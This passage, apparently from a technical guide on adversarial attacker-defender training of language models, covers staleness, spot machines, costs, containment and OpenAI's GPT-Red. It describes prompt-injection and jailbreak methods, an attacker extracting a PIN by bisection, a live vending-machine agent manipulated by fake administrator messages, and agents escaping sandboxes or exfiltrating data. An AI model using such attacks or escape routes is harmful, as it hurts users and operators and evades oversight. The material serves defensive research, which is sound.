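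The trainer can also start calculating the update from finished exchanges while others are still running. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for ordinary GRPO. The trainer adds up the gradients as exchanges arrive and changes the weights only when it has them all, so the result is the same as if it had waited. This works because GRPO compares each output only with others in its group. Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO also normalise advantages across the whole batch, so they can't calculate any final advantage until the last reward arrives. To start early, a team would have to change that step, for example by using averages from earlier batches.

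### Generating ahead of training

Asynchronous training removes more of the waiting. The engines keep writing with slightly old weights while the trainer works on an earlier batch. The cost is staleness, the number of updates by which the weights that wrote a text lag behind the weights in training:

staleness = version that the trainer is updating − oldest version that wrote any part of the text

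If the trainer is updating version 10, a reply that version 8 began and version 9 finished has a staleness of 2. Developers usually set a maximum staleness and make the system wait or discard text rather than exceed it.

Yang and colleagues measured how the limit affects speed, in tokens per second on four H100s, for a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics problems.

| Staleness limit | CTRL | verl, taking turns |
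|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,129 | 5,159 |
| 2 | 7,303 | 6,157 |
| 4 | 7,788 | 5,898 |

Raising the limit from 0 to 2 made CTRL 42% faster, while raising it from 2 to 4 added only 7% and doubled the average staleness. verl was slower with a limit of 4 than with a limit of 2.

The table measures speed, not how much the model learned. The usual algorithms partly correct for staleness by multiplying each token's effect by a ratio:

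ratio = current probability of the token ÷ its probability when the engine wrote it

They also limit how much this ratio can affect an update, but the correction gets worse as the versions diverge. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that updates become brittle at high staleness and can destabilise the later part of training. It proposes a tighter limit on the ratio for stale text.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates staleness that builds up while a model is writing from staleness that builds up while finished text waits for the trainer. The second kind suggests that the engines are producing more than the trainer can use. The paper's method, PACE, discards the stalest text, in an amount that depends on how full the queue is. On mathematics tasks, this gave better results than asynchronous training without a filter and kept most of the gain in speed.

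The one relevant result from attacker and defender training is in AdvGame, where generating text from a running average of older weights helped DPO but hurt GRPO. A running average isn't the same as a delay of two updates, but the result is a good reason to start a GRPO loop with a staleness limit of zero and to check the defender's safety before raising the limit.

### When the opponent is out of date

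In ordinary reinforcement learning, only the model in training can be out of date, but in this loop its opponent can be too. Suppose the attacker writes a comment that fools version 18 of the defender. By the time the attacker trains on the result, the defender has reached version 20, which would have ignored the comment. The attacker then gets a reward for an attack that no longer works. The defender has the same problem if it trains on attacks that the current attacker no longer uses.

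The ratio above doesn't fix this, because it covers only the text that the model in training wrote. In principle, the attacker's trainer could also multiply by a ratio for the defender's whole reply, which compares how likely the current defender is to write that reply with how likely the earlier defender was. But small changes in each token's probability compound. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the whole reply has become about 145 times as likely, so the few exchanges with the largest ratios would dominate the update.

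It's more practical to control which versions meet:

- All attempts in a GRPO group should face the same version of the opponent. Otherwise an attack may score above the group's average only because it met an older and weaker defender.
- The controller should record both version numbers with every exchange, and apply a separate limit to each.
- When a loop with alternating blocks switches roles, it should discard any exchanges that involve the old version of the model that has just finished training. Within a block, the frozen opponent can't go out of date.

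*SafeReview* applies the last rule strictly by having the finished attacker write new injections for the defender, which requires extra generation. *FlexMARL* also keeps its model versions consistent while generation and training overlap, but its models cooperate.

None of these systems papers tested how stale the opponent can be before it harms adversarial training. The limit probably depends on how fast the opponent changes, so one that works late in training may be too loose at the start.

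### Using machines that the provider can take back

Cloud providers sell spare capacity at a discount as spot machines, which they can reclaim at short notice. *Spotlight* (2026) reports that spot GPUs cost 71.5% less than reserved ones. Spot machines suit generation better than training. The GPUs in a training job exchange data constantly and need fast connections, but spot GPUs tend to be spread across many machines with slow connections between them. Losing one GPU can also stop the whole training job. Engines that generate replies need little contact with each other, so losing one affects only the replies it was writing.

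Wu and colleagues' system, RLBoost, trains on reserved GPUs and does much of its generation on spot ones. Each step runs like this:

1. The spot machines fetch the new weights. The reserved GPUs would otherwise be idle, so they begin writing replies.
2. After a set time, the reserved GPUs switch to training, and the spot machines continue their unfinished replies.
3. The controller saves every token as it arrives. If the provider takes a machine back, the controller sends the prompt and the partial reply to another machine, which reads them once and carries on.
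4. The controller adjusts the length of the first stage according to how many spot machines are available. If there are none, the reserved GPUs do everything.

Wu and colleagues tested RLBoost on mathematics problems, with Qwen models of 8 to 32 billion weights. Training ran 1.51 to 1.97 times as fast as on the reserved GPUs alone. Some of the speedup came from the extra GPUs, so cost is a fairer measure. RLBoost processed 28% to 49% more tokens for the same money. For the model with 14 billion weights, the saving ranged from 53% when spot machines were plentiful to 37% when they were scarce. Wu and colleagues reproduced the interruptions by replaying a real record of spot availability on ordinary machines.

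An attacker and defender loop might save less from spot machines than RLBoost did. Replies in RLBoost's tests could run to 14,000 tokens, so generation took up to 73% of each step before any of it moved to spot machines. With 500-token replies, fetching the weights takes up a larger share of each step, and the loop has two models to fetch. The team should also keep one reserved engine for each model, because losing the only machine that runs the defender would stop every exchange.

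| Part | Can it run on spot machines? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Generation engines | Yes | Partial replies saved elsewhere |
| Judge | Yes | Repeat any request that gets no verdict |
| Sandboxes | Yes, with care | Restore a saved state or restart the exchange |
| Trainers | Usually not | Frequent checkpoints |
| Controller and storage | No | An ordinary machine and durable storage |

An interrupted agent may already have deleted a file or sent an email, so resuming it in a fresh sandbox would put it in an environment that doesn't match its history. Dropping interrupted exchanges is also a mistake, because the models would then train on too few long tasks. A machine with a 1% chance of disappearing in any minute will interrupt 2% of two-minute exchanges but 18% of twenty-minute ones.

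Reserved machines can fail too, so every loop needs checkpoints. A checkpoint should contain:

- both models' weights, or their adapters, and the running averages that Adam keeps for each;
- the reference models for the KL penalty, if they change during training as SafeReview's do;
- which model is training, and how far it has got in its block;
- the position in the list of scenarios and the state of the random number generator;
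- any saved attackers and past attacks that the loop replays.

The controller should save both models at the same moment. If it restored the attacker from step 400 and the defender from step 350, the defender would face an attacker with 50 more steps of training. When all the weights train, the two models' weights and averages take about 168 GB. With AdvGRPO's adapters they take about 4 GB, so the team can save them much more often.

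A common rule of thumb gives the time to leave between checkpoints:

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between interruptions)

If saving takes one minute and interruptions come every ten hours on average, the best interval is about 35 minutes.

### Keeping the attacker contained

A trained attacker is dangerous outside the loop because its attacks often work on models it wasn't trained against. AdvGRPO's attacker succeeded on most requests against three such models. Its adapters are also small enough to copy in seconds, and anyone can download the public model they attach to.

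Liu and colleagues suggest three safeguards for releasing models trained with Self-RedTeam. Developers can use the system prompt to instruct the model to refuse requests that resemble the instructions for its attacker role, run a safety classifier on its inputs and outputs, and require people to agree to conditions of use before downloading it. The first two protect a model that its developer runs as a service, but someone with a copy of the weights can remove both. The third depends on people keeping their word. Keeping the attacker's weights private is therefore much more reliable, but a developer can do that while releasing the defender only if the attacker is a separate model, as OpenAI's GPT-Red is.

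The attacker's checkpoints should have their own storage and encryption keys. Only the attacker's trainer and engine need to read the checkpoints. The defender's trainer needs the attacks but not the attacker's weights. The account that publishes finished models should have access only to the defender. Spot machines complicate this, because each one that runs the attacker holds another copy of the weights. A team can avoid the problem by using spot machines for the defender and the judge and keeping the attacker on reserved ones.

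The transcripts need the same protection. They contain attacks that worked and the harmful answers those attacks produced, so a thief wouldn't need to run the attacker.

Sandboxes protect everyone else from what the models do. Defenders are expected to fall for some prompt injections during training and may then try to send data to an outside address, so the sandbox should have no open internet connection. The email server, websites and software packages that a task needs can be local copies. Developers should also block the internal address that provides access credentials on many cloud machines, because an agent that can run commands might use those credentials to reach the team's storage. The judge and the reward code should run outside the sandbox, where neither model can change them.

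Each exchange should run in a new sandbox that shares no files or network with the others. A mistake in the set-up can leave a sandbox connected to the internet or to other sandboxes, so teams should test for this by trying to reach both from inside one, and repeat the test whenever the set-up changes.

The controller should log every tool call and every blocked connection, along with the versions of both models, and keep the log where the sandboxes can't alter it. A sudden rise in blocked connections may mean that the attacker has found a new injection or that an agent is trying to get out of its sandbox, and developers can use the log to tell which.

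Before starting, the team should also check what its suppliers allow. The loop deliberately produces large amounts of harmful text, which an automated abuse check may flag as a real attack. If the judge is a commercial model, all that text goes to another company. AdvGRPO used GPT-4.1 both as a judge and as a target for the attacker's early training, and a supplier might allow one of these uses but not the other. It's best to get written permission for each use, since a suspended account could stop the run and cut the team off from its checkpoints.

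## What a run costs and how to spend less

A single run of a small loop is cheap. The GPUs for one run of Self-RedTeam cost about $77 at late-2026 prices. Finding out whether the method works costs many times more, because the team has to repeat the run, train other versions for comparison and test all the resulting models.

### The cost formula

The cost of one run has four parts:

cost of a run = (GPUs × hours × price per GPU-hour) + (judge and target calls × price per call) + (sandbox-hours × price per sandbox-hour) + (gigabytes stored × months × price per gigabyte per month)

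The hours include time the GPUs spend loading models or waiting. The second part applies only if the team pays another company for each call to a judge, or to a target that the attacker practises on. If the judge runs on the team's own GPUs, the first part covers it.

A project adds repeated runs and tests:

cost of a project = (versions × seeds × cost of a run) ÷ (1 − share of runs that fail) + early training of the attacker + final tests

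The versions are the full method and the altered ones the team compares it with. If one run in five fails, the team must start an average of 1.25 runs for each one it finishes. Budgeting for 1.25 full runs slightly overstates the cost, since some runs fail early.

### Prices in late 2026

In late November 2026, the cloud provider Nebius charged $5.40 an hour for an H200 and $4.50 for an H100 on demand, meaning without a long-term commitment, according to its *AI Cloud pricing*. Both prices had risen by more than half since May, from $3.50 and $2.95. Interruptible machines started at $0.79 an hour for either GPU, but that price can change every 15 minutes.

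On-demand H100 prices differ about threefold between providers. Nebius and Runpod publish their own prices, IntuitionLabs compiled two of the others, and Spheron, which also sells GPU time, checked the last three in July 2026.

| Provider | One H100 for one hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda | $3.99 | IntuitionLabs |
| Runpod, Secure Cloud | $4.39 | Runpod |
| Nebius | $4.50 | Nebius |
| CoreWeave | $6.16 | IntuitionLabs |
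| Amazon | about $6.88 | Spheron |
| Google | about $10.98 | Spheron |
| Microsoft | about $12.29 | Spheron |

The provider with the lowest hourly price isn't always the cheapest for a given run. Runpod sells no interruptible machines, so a team that wants them needs another provider. CoreWeave's price of $49.24 an hour is for a machine with eight H100s, so a team that needs only four GPUs would waste half the machine unless it ran two seeds side by side.

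Storage is a small expense if the team deletes what it doesn't need. Nebius charges $0.08 a month per gibibyte (1.07 GB) for shared file storage. Storing twenty full checkpoints of 168 GB, each covering two 7-billion-weight models, would cost about $250 a month, while storing twenty checkpoints of AdvGRPO's adapters would cost about $6. When a machine stops, Nebius stops charging for its GPUs but keeps charging for its disks. According to Spheron, storage and data transfer add 5% to 15% to the bill at the three largest providers.

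Sandboxes can be a large expense when the defender is an agent, but jailbreak training doesn't need them. Nebius' machines without GPUs start at $0.06 an hour. At that price, if each step has 256 exchanges and each exchange occupies one machine for five minutes, the sandboxes cost $1.28 per step, or $384 over 300 steps.

### From one run to a project

Liu and colleagues timed four versions of their training on four H200s, two of them with the added chat data.

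| Training | Llama, 8 billion weights | Qwen, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 1 h 51 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Self-play | 2 h 43 min | 2 h 14 min |
| Fixed prompts and chat data | 3 h 35 min | 2 h 35 min |
| Self-play and chat data | 3 h 33 min | 2 h 59 min |

The last version is the full method. On Llama it costs:

4 GPUs × 3.55 hours = 14.2 GPU-hours

14.2 GPU-hours × $5.40 = $77

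The judge, WildGuard, runs on the same four GPUs, so it adds no per-call fees. The same run would have cost $50 at the May price.

Suppose a team wants to know whether self-play improves the Llama model. It trains all four versions with three seeds each, and one run in five fails. It then tests the 12 trained models and the original on standard benchmarks, which might take 4 GPU-hours per model. Finally, it trains a new attacker against each of the three main defenders, at roughly the cost of a self-play run without chat data.

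| Item | GPU-hours | Cost at $5.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Four versions with three seeds each | 140 | $758 |
| Failed runs | 35 | $189 |
| Benchmarks for 13 models | 52 | $281 |
| Three new attackers | 33 | $176 |
| Total | 260 | $1,404 |

The project costs about 18 times as much as the single run. This estimate is in line with the original research, in which Liu and colleagues trained five versions of each of five models, and their runs took two to four hours on average. Those runs add up to 200 to 400 GPU-hours, or $1,080 to $2,160, not counting repeats. The engineers' time would probably cost more than the GPUs.

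Adding seeds is an expensive way to improve precision, because precision grows only with the square root of the number of seeds. In AdvGRPO's ablation, the full method's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak had a standard deviation of 5.4 points between seeds, so the average of three seeds has a standard error of about 3.1 points. Halving that error takes 12 seeds, which would cost about $920 for the full version of Self-RedTeam alone.

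A method that works with the same settings on different models saves tuning runs. Liu and colleagues moved from Llama to Qwen without changing the learning rate, batch size, KL penalty or weight of the chat data.

### Why self-play takes longer

Without chat data, self-play took 47% longer for Llama and 44% longer for Qwen than training on fixed prompts. With either method, the defender writes 100 replies for every 100 prompts. In self-play, the model also plays the attacker and rewrites 50 of those prompts, so it has 150 outputs to write and learn from. Training time grew almost in proportion to the number of outputs.

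With chat data, self-play and training on fixed prompts took nearly the same time on Llama, which Liu and colleagues present as a sign of efficiency. On Qwen, however, self-play still took 15% longer. Chat data should narrow the gap somewhat, because it adds work to both versions and so shrinks the attacker's share of the total. But this can't explain why the gap nearly disappeared on Llama, where the same chat data added 105 minutes with fixed prompts and only 50 with self-play. Differences in reply length or machine speed might be responsible. A team planning a budget should allow about 45% more time for self-play without chat data, and shouldn't assume that it will take no extra time with chat data.

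### What SafeReview's hours mean

The cost of *SafeReview* is harder to estimate. Xin and colleagues ran three iterations on eight H100s. They report about 14 GPU-hours per iteration for training the attacker and "∼2 hours" for the defender, without saying whether the latter means GPU-hours or wall-clock hours. The 14 GPU-hours might cover only the four GPUs that trained the attacker, and not the other four, which ran the reviewer at the same time.

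| Reading | GPU-hours per iteration | Total for three iterations | Cost at $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both figures are GPU-hours for all the GPUs | 14 + 2 = 16 | 48 | $216 |
| The defender took two hours on eight GPUs | 14 + 16 = 30 | 90 | $405 |
| As above, and the 14 GPU-hours leave out the reviewer | 28 + 16 = 44 | 132 | $594 |

The defender trains for only 30 steps per iteration with a batch size of 8, so two GPU-hours, or 15 minutes on eight GPUs, is plausible. Still, the highest estimate is almost three times the lowest. Teams that publish a method should report how many GPUs they rented and for how long, so that anyone can calculate the cost.

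### What the judge costs

Each call to AdvGRPO's judge, GPT-4.1, costs money. The settings that Bullwinkel and colleagues used allow a rough estimate of the number of calls. Each step has a batch size of 4, taken here to mean four objectives, with eight attempts at each, which makes 32 exchanges. Each model trains for half of the 500 steps. The judge scores both the attacker's prompt and the defender's reply when the attacker trains, but needs to score only the reply when the defender trains.

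attacker's steps: 250 × 32 × 2 = 16,000 calls

defender's steps: 250 × 32 × 1 = 8,000 calls

Suppose each call has the judge read 1,500 tokens, including the rubric, and write 100. With illustrative prices of $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written, the cost is:

cost per call = $0.0030 + $0.0008 = $0.0038

24,000 calls × $0.0038 = $91

The attacker's early training adds $49 for 12,800 judge calls over 200 steps. GPT-4.1 is also the target, so the team must pay for its 6,400 replies, which cost $32 if it reads 500 tokens and writes 500 each time. The total for one run is then $172, and it rises or falls in proportion to the supplier's prices.

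Judging can cost about as much as the GPUs. IntuitionLabs puts an A100 at less than $1 an hour on the open market. If the 500 steps took a day on AdvGRPO's four A100s, the GPUs would cost less than $96 and the judge would cost $91. Judging the ablation's 12 runs, at 300 steps each, would cost about $660.

Self-RedTeam avoids this expense by using a small judge. The run trains on about 25,600 exchanges, so even one call per exchange at $0.0038 would add $97 and more than double the cost.

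### Stopping when the gains flatten

Stopping sooner often saves the most. AdvGRPO allows up to 500 steps, but its ablation used 300, or 40% fewer. Liu and colleagues planned the learning rate schedule for 300 steps and stopped at 200.

Training for too long can also make the defender worse. Xin and colleagues tested their reviewer after 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps of training. The correlation between its scores and the true scores rose to 0.409 at step 30 and fell to 0.390 at step 40. The best stopping point depends on the measure, though. The reviewer accepted 31% of the attacked papers at step 40, which was closer to the true acceptance rate of 33.7% than the 47.5% it accepted at step 30. Xin and colleagues chose step 30 and reported its correlation as their main result, so they seem to have chosen the stopping point on the same papers they used for the final test. The reviewer may therefore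 do somewhat worse on new papers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues stop training when the attack reward levels off. Checking for this costs nothing extra because the judge has already produced the scores. But the reward can level off because the attacker keeps using the same story, even if the defender is still vulnerable to other attacks.

A safer rule uses attacks that neither model trains on:

1. Every 50 steps, test the defender on 200 such attacks and 100 harmless requests.
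2. Stop after two tests in a row without a clear improvement in safety, or as soon as the defender answers too few of the harmless requests.
3. Keep the last version that clearly improved and still answered enough harmless requests.

If 20% of the attacks succeed, a test with 200 attacks has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a gain of one or two points may be noise. For a run like AdvGRPO's, stopping at step 300 instead of 500 saves 9,600 judge calls, while the six tests use 1,800, for a net saving of about a third of the judging. The team uses the attacks in these tests to choose which defender to keep, so the final test needs different ones.

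### Using a small judge for the easy cases

Many verdicts are easy. A small classifier can recognise a plain refusal, so the team needs the expensive judge only for doubtful cases:

cost per verdict = cost of the small judge + share of doubtful cases × cost of the strong judge

A case might count as doubtful if the small judge gives a probability of harm between 10% and 90%, or if two small judges disagree. If a fifth of the cases are doubtful and only those go to the strong judge, the strong judge's bill falls by 80%. In the AdvGRPO example, that would save $73 of the $91, minus the cost of running the small judge.

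The risk is that the small judge will be confident when it's wrong. Both models train on its verdicts, including the wrong ones, so such cases may become more common during training. The 8-billion-weight judge in TriPlay-RL misclassified more than a third of its test examples even after training, and a small judge won't necessarily be unsure when it's wrong. The team should also send a random 5% of the confident cases to the strong judge. In the example, that adds 960 calls, which cost less than $4. If the two judges start to disagree more often, the team should widen the range of doubtful cases or replace the small judge.

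Other savings don't require a second judge:

- Run the program's checks first. If one of AdvGRPO's checks for cheating has already set a reward to zero, the judge doesn't need to score that text.
- Ask for several scores in one call. WildGuard answers three questions about each exchange at once. If AdvGRPO's judge scored the prompt and the reply together, the attacker's steps would need half as many calls. However, a clever prompt might then influence the score for the reply.
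- Use each batch more than once. Bullwinkel and colleagues make two updates from each batch of exchanges, so they generate and judge half as much text per update. The second update uses text that is one update old, and further updates would increase the staleness.

### Reusing a trained attacker

A team can reuse one attacker to train more than one defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker to carry out attacks over several messages, with GPT-4.1 as the target. When they tested it on three models it had never trained against, it succeeded on 82% to 93% of harmful requests, depending on the benchmark and the target. A team that already has such an attacker can start co-training a new defender right away.

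For each defender after the first, this would save AdvGRPO's 200 steps of early training, or 29% of its 700 steps. It would also save $81 of the $172 in calls, because the early training uses GPT-4.1 as both target and judge. Across three defenders, it would save 19% of the steps.

When a team reuses an attacker, the copy from just before co-training is probably a better starting point than the copy from the end of the last co-training run, which has adapted to one defender and may rely on a few tricks. The later copy can join the pool of past attackers. Reusing either copy for every defender could leave them all with the same weaknesses, so the team should sometimes train a new attacker from scratch.

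A team could save more by freezing the reused attacker, because half of the co-training steps update it. But the defender would then train against an opponent that never adapts. When Wen and colleagues froze the attacker in MAGIC, the defender gave fewer harmful answers but also refused more harmless requests.

### Training adapters instead of all the weights

With LoRA adapters, two 7-billion-parameter models and a judge of the same size need about 133 GB for weights, training and stored tokens, compared with 353 GB when all the weights are trained. They therefore fit on two 80 GB GPUs instead of five. Two H100s cost $9 an hour at Nebius, and five would cost $22.50. A provider that rents only eight-GPU machines would charge $36 an hour at the same price per GPU.

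Each run saves less than you might expect from these prices, because two GPUs work more slowly than five. Adapters do reduce the computation somewhat. Ordinary training has three stages that take about equal work per token: running the model, passing the error back through the layers, and calculating a gradient for every weight. Adapters remove nearly all of the last stage, so the trainers do about a third less work. If training is 35% of the loop's work, that reduces the total by about 12%.

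With adapters, the team also doesn't need a second copy of each model for the KL penalty. This saves 14 GB of memory per model but doesn't reduce computation, because the starting model still has to process every text.

Adapters may limit what the defender can learn. Liu and colleagues argue that methods based on LoRA depend too much on the type of model. Their evidence includes results for circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful text. Circuit breakers reduced Llama's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 67.5% to 31.2%, but Qwen's barely changed, going from 86.4% to 86.5%. This is weak evidence against adapters in general, because circuit breakers differ from self-play in many other ways, and AdvGRPO's adapters worked well on Qwen. Before committing to adapters, a team could train one defender with adapters and one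 without, then compare them.

### Ending exchanges early

Once an attack has succeeded, further messages add little. AdvGRPO's longer conversations have up to three attacker messages in training, and the program ends a conversation when the attack reward passes 0.9. If each message has the same chance s of passing that mark:

average number of messages = 1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)²

If each attacker message has a 50% chance of succeeding, ending the exchange at the first success cuts the average from 3 attacker messages to 1.75, so the loop generates and judges 42% less. With a 10% chance, the average is 2.71, a saving of only 10%. Ending exchanges early therefore saves the most while the attacker is ahead, and less as the defender improves. It saves nothing on single-message attacks.

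If the judge wrongly reports a success and the conversation stops, the attacker can't learn from the rest of it. With agents, the team also loses information about the defender. An agent that has just sent a bank statement to a stranger might still finish sorting the email, or notice the mistake and warn the user. If the reward depends on such behaviour, the conversation has to continue.

### Skipping groups with equal rewards

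GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward, so the trainer can skip it. With yes-or-no rewards and eight attempts, the share of such groups depends on how often attacks succeed:

share of groups with equal rewards = p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

If 4% of attacks succeed, the rewards within a group are all equal in 72% of groups. That share falls to 17% if 20% of attacks succeed, and to below 1% if half do. Graded scores produce fewer exact ties.

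Skipping training on groups that have nothing to compare saves a limited amount, because the loop has already generated and judged their text. In Tava's first experiment, these made up 61% of groups at the start and 11% at the end. If training is 35% of the work, skipping them would save about 21% of the total at the start and 4% at the end.

Giving up on a scenario if the first four attempts fail would discard rare successes, which are the most informative, although it would also save generation. If each attack has a 5% chance of working, a full group of eight contains at least one success 34% of the time. Giving up after four failures would lose 45% of those groups.

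Skipping tied groups can also change what the defender learns. Bullwinkel and colleagues still apply the KL penalty to the text of these groups, which keeps the model near its starting point. Skipping the text removes that penalty. This matters most for harmless requests, because a defender that answers them all equally well produces many ties, and most of the remaining groups may then come from harmful requests. The team should count harmless and harmful groups separately and keep some of the tied harmless ones for the KL penalty.

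### Cost per point of attack success removed

To compare methods, a team needs to relate the cost to the result:

cost per point = cost of training ÷ (attack success rate before − attack success rate after)

The cost-effectiveness measure needs a limit on lost usefulness, or a defender that refuses every request would score well. It should also use attacks held out from training.

The table applies this to Liu and colleagues' four timed versions, using the share of harmful answers to WildJailbreak's disguised requests and a price of $5.40 per GPU-hour. A version is within the limits if neither the share of disguised harmless requests it answers nor its chat win rate against GPT-4o falls by more than five points.

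| Model and training | Cost | Harmful answers | Points removed | Cost per point | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | – | 67.5% | – | – | – |
| Llama, fixed prompts | $40 | 34.5% | 33.0 | $1.21 | Yes |
| Llama, self-play | $59 | 14.0% | 53.5 | $1.10 | No |
| Llama, fixed prompts and chat data | $78 | 25.9% | 41.6 | $1.86 | Yes |
| Llama, self-play and chat data | $77 | 21.4% | 46.1 | $1.66 | Yes |
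| Qwen, before training | – | 86.4% | – | – | – |
| Qwen, fixed prompts | $33 | 59.4% | 27.0 | $1.24 | No |
| Qwen, self-play | $48 | 31.8% | 54.6 | $0.88 | No |
| Qwen, fixed prompts and chat data | $56 | 56.6% | 29.8 | $1.88 | Yes |
| Qwen, self-play and chat data | $64 | 48.9% | 37.5 | $1.72 | Yes |

Among the versions within the limits, self-play with chat data costs the least per point for Qwen, while fixed prompts alone cost the least for Llama. Plain self-play would be the best value for both models without the limits, but it lowers the share of harmless requests Llama answers by 13 points and Qwen's chat win rate by almost 13 points.

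The average cost per percentage point can be misleading, however, because the first points are usually the easiest to remove. Fixed prompts look cheap for Llama partly because training stops with 34.5% of the answers still harmful. The cost of the next improvement is more useful. Moving from fixed prompts to self-play with chat data costs $36.76 more for Llama and removes another 13.1 points, at about $2.80 each. For Qwen, adding self-play to training that already includes chat data costs $8.47 more and removes 7.7 points, at $1.10 each. A team that needs a safer defender would probably accept either price.

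The choice of benchmark can reverse the result. On HarmBench's known jailbreaks, models trained by self-play with chat data gave harmful answers slightly more often than models trained on fixed prompts with chat data (14.4% versus 13.7% for Llama, and 16.1% versus 15.9% for Qwen). The extra $8.47 for Qwen brought no improvement on this benchmark. A team should calculate the cost per point on several benchmarks, including the attacks it most expects its defender to face.

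## How laboratories run the loop on production models

The training runs in the last section fit on a single machine with four or eight GPUs. OpenAI used roughly as much computing for its attacker, GPT-Red, as it uses for reinforcement learning on one of its production GPT-5 models. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run. Anthropic's Anvil, announced in November 2026, instead relies on existing Claude models with good tools.

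### GPT-Red's scenarios

OpenAI builds most of its scenarios from tasks it already uses to train its models for ordinary work. The program pauses the defender partway through a task, lets the attacker change something the defender is about to read, and then lets the defender continue. As OpenAI adds new kinds of work to its ordinary training, it can turn them into attack scenarios too.

There are four main kinds:

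- **Direct injections.** The attacker writes a lower-priority message to make the defender break one of the developer's rules, such as always replying in a certain format.
- **Indirect injections.** The attacker edits a web page, an email, a calendar entry, a file in a coding project or the output of some other tool.
- **Images.** The attacker uses an image generator to make an advertisement on a web page, for example, or a scanned document. If its image replaces one the defender needs, the new image must keep the facts required for the task.
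- **Jailbreaks.** The attacker steers an innocent conversation towards a forbidden request, for example from debugging software to writing malware.

In the indirect scenarios, the attacker can change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. It can't edit the file that holds a user's standing instructions to a coding agent, because a real outsider couldn't either. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text where its attack will go.

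GPT-Red can also test a draft by saving it as a file and calling a tool that inserts it into the scenario and runs the defender. The tool returns the defender's actions, comments from judge models and often the probability of each token, which can show that a failed attack came close to succeeding. GPT-Red can write programs that test many variations at once. In one scenario, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the possible numbers into groups and testing which group held the right one.

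Wallace and colleagues measured the value of this tool with an attacker they hadn't trained for the job. They compared separate attempts against the defender with an equally long series in which the attacker could learn from each result. The series produced more successful attacks, and the difference grew with the number of tries.

### Rewards for the two sides

For direct injections, a program checks whether the defender broke a rule and often gives the two sides opposite rewards. For indirect injections, the rewards are less symmetrical, and the defender also has to finish the user's task, as in the bicycle example.

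In the jailbreak scenarios, a judge uses a rubric to score how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving only safe help. The program rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have. It also rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation or another small change. AdvGRPO guards against the same trick more crudely, by searching for headings and blocks of code.

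Wallace and colleagues do not describe any harmless counterparts to these jailbreak scenarios, whereas half of Self-RedTeam's prompts are harmless. If there were none, the defender would have to learn not to refuse harmless requests from the ordinary tasks in its training.

### A population of defenders

OpenAI has trained an attacker against a varied pool of defenders, an approach that Bullwinkel and colleagues suggested but hadn't tried. In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. A pool makes narrow attacks less rewarding, because an attack that beats one model may fail on another.

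Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that had beaten each defender on the other eight. Many didn't transfer well, so the attacker had learned to look for the weaknesses of particular models. GPT-Red's opponents included OpenAI's past models up to GPT-5.5, the company's most robust model at the time. GPT-Red also started from GPT-5.5's weights. To preserve its other abilities, OpenAI mixed in ordinary training on following instructions, coding and honesty.

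Wallace and colleagues judged how varied GPT-Red's attacks were by reading them. They don't report embedding distances or an effective number of tactics, so it's hard to compare GPT-Red with the attackers in Tava's experiments, whose attacks became much less varied even while the defender was learning.

Smaller experiments give more direct evidence about the loop. Wallace and colleagues ran saved versions of an attacker against saved versions of its defender, and later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version. This attacker was therefore improving, not just cycling through the same strategies. When they trained an attacker without updating the defender, it did well against that defender but worse against others, and it was more likely to rely on a few tactics.

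OpenAI also trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model, a prompted model that could test its drafts, and a model that learned through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the most robust defender, and did so fastest. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's loop itself makes a defender safer, although the test used a smaller GPT-5 model and measured only direct injections.

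### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

OpenAI divides the work into two stages:

1. It trains GPT-Red against the pool of defenders, which learn at the same time.
2. The finished GPT-Red writes prompt injections, and OpenAI includes them in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, along with ordinary tasks and other safety training.

GPT-5.6 therefore trains against an attacker that is no longer being updated. The second stage resembles a long round against a frozen opponent and carries the same risk that the defender will overfit to its attacks. OpenAI guards against this by using many varied attacks from GPT-Red and by repeating the process with a stronger attacker for later models. Earlier versions of GPT-Red helped train each production model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement.

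Wallace and colleagues expect the process to sustain itself, because each more robust model gives the next attacker a harder opponent to learn from. Training the attacker separately is also practical, because OpenAI can train the production model without training an attacker at the same time.

### How good is GPT-Red at attacking?

OpenAI tested GPT-Red in a copy of a 2025 public competition in which people wrote indirect injections. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, and the defender was GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports in its July 2026 announcement that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, but doesn't say how many scenarios there were.

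Training explains only part of this difference. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack without testing it. When it could test drafts on the defender, it did much better, though not as well as GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues also point out that people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

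In another test, GPT-Red attacked a real agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talked to customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could watch the agent's tool calls. GPT-Red's three goals were to reduce the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

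It achieved all three on the real machine, using invented details to make its message look like it came from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and work on new safeguards was under way when it announced the result. The test shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live agent, but it covers only one system, and most outside attackers wouldn't have such an accurate simulation.

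### How much safer did GPT-5.6 become?

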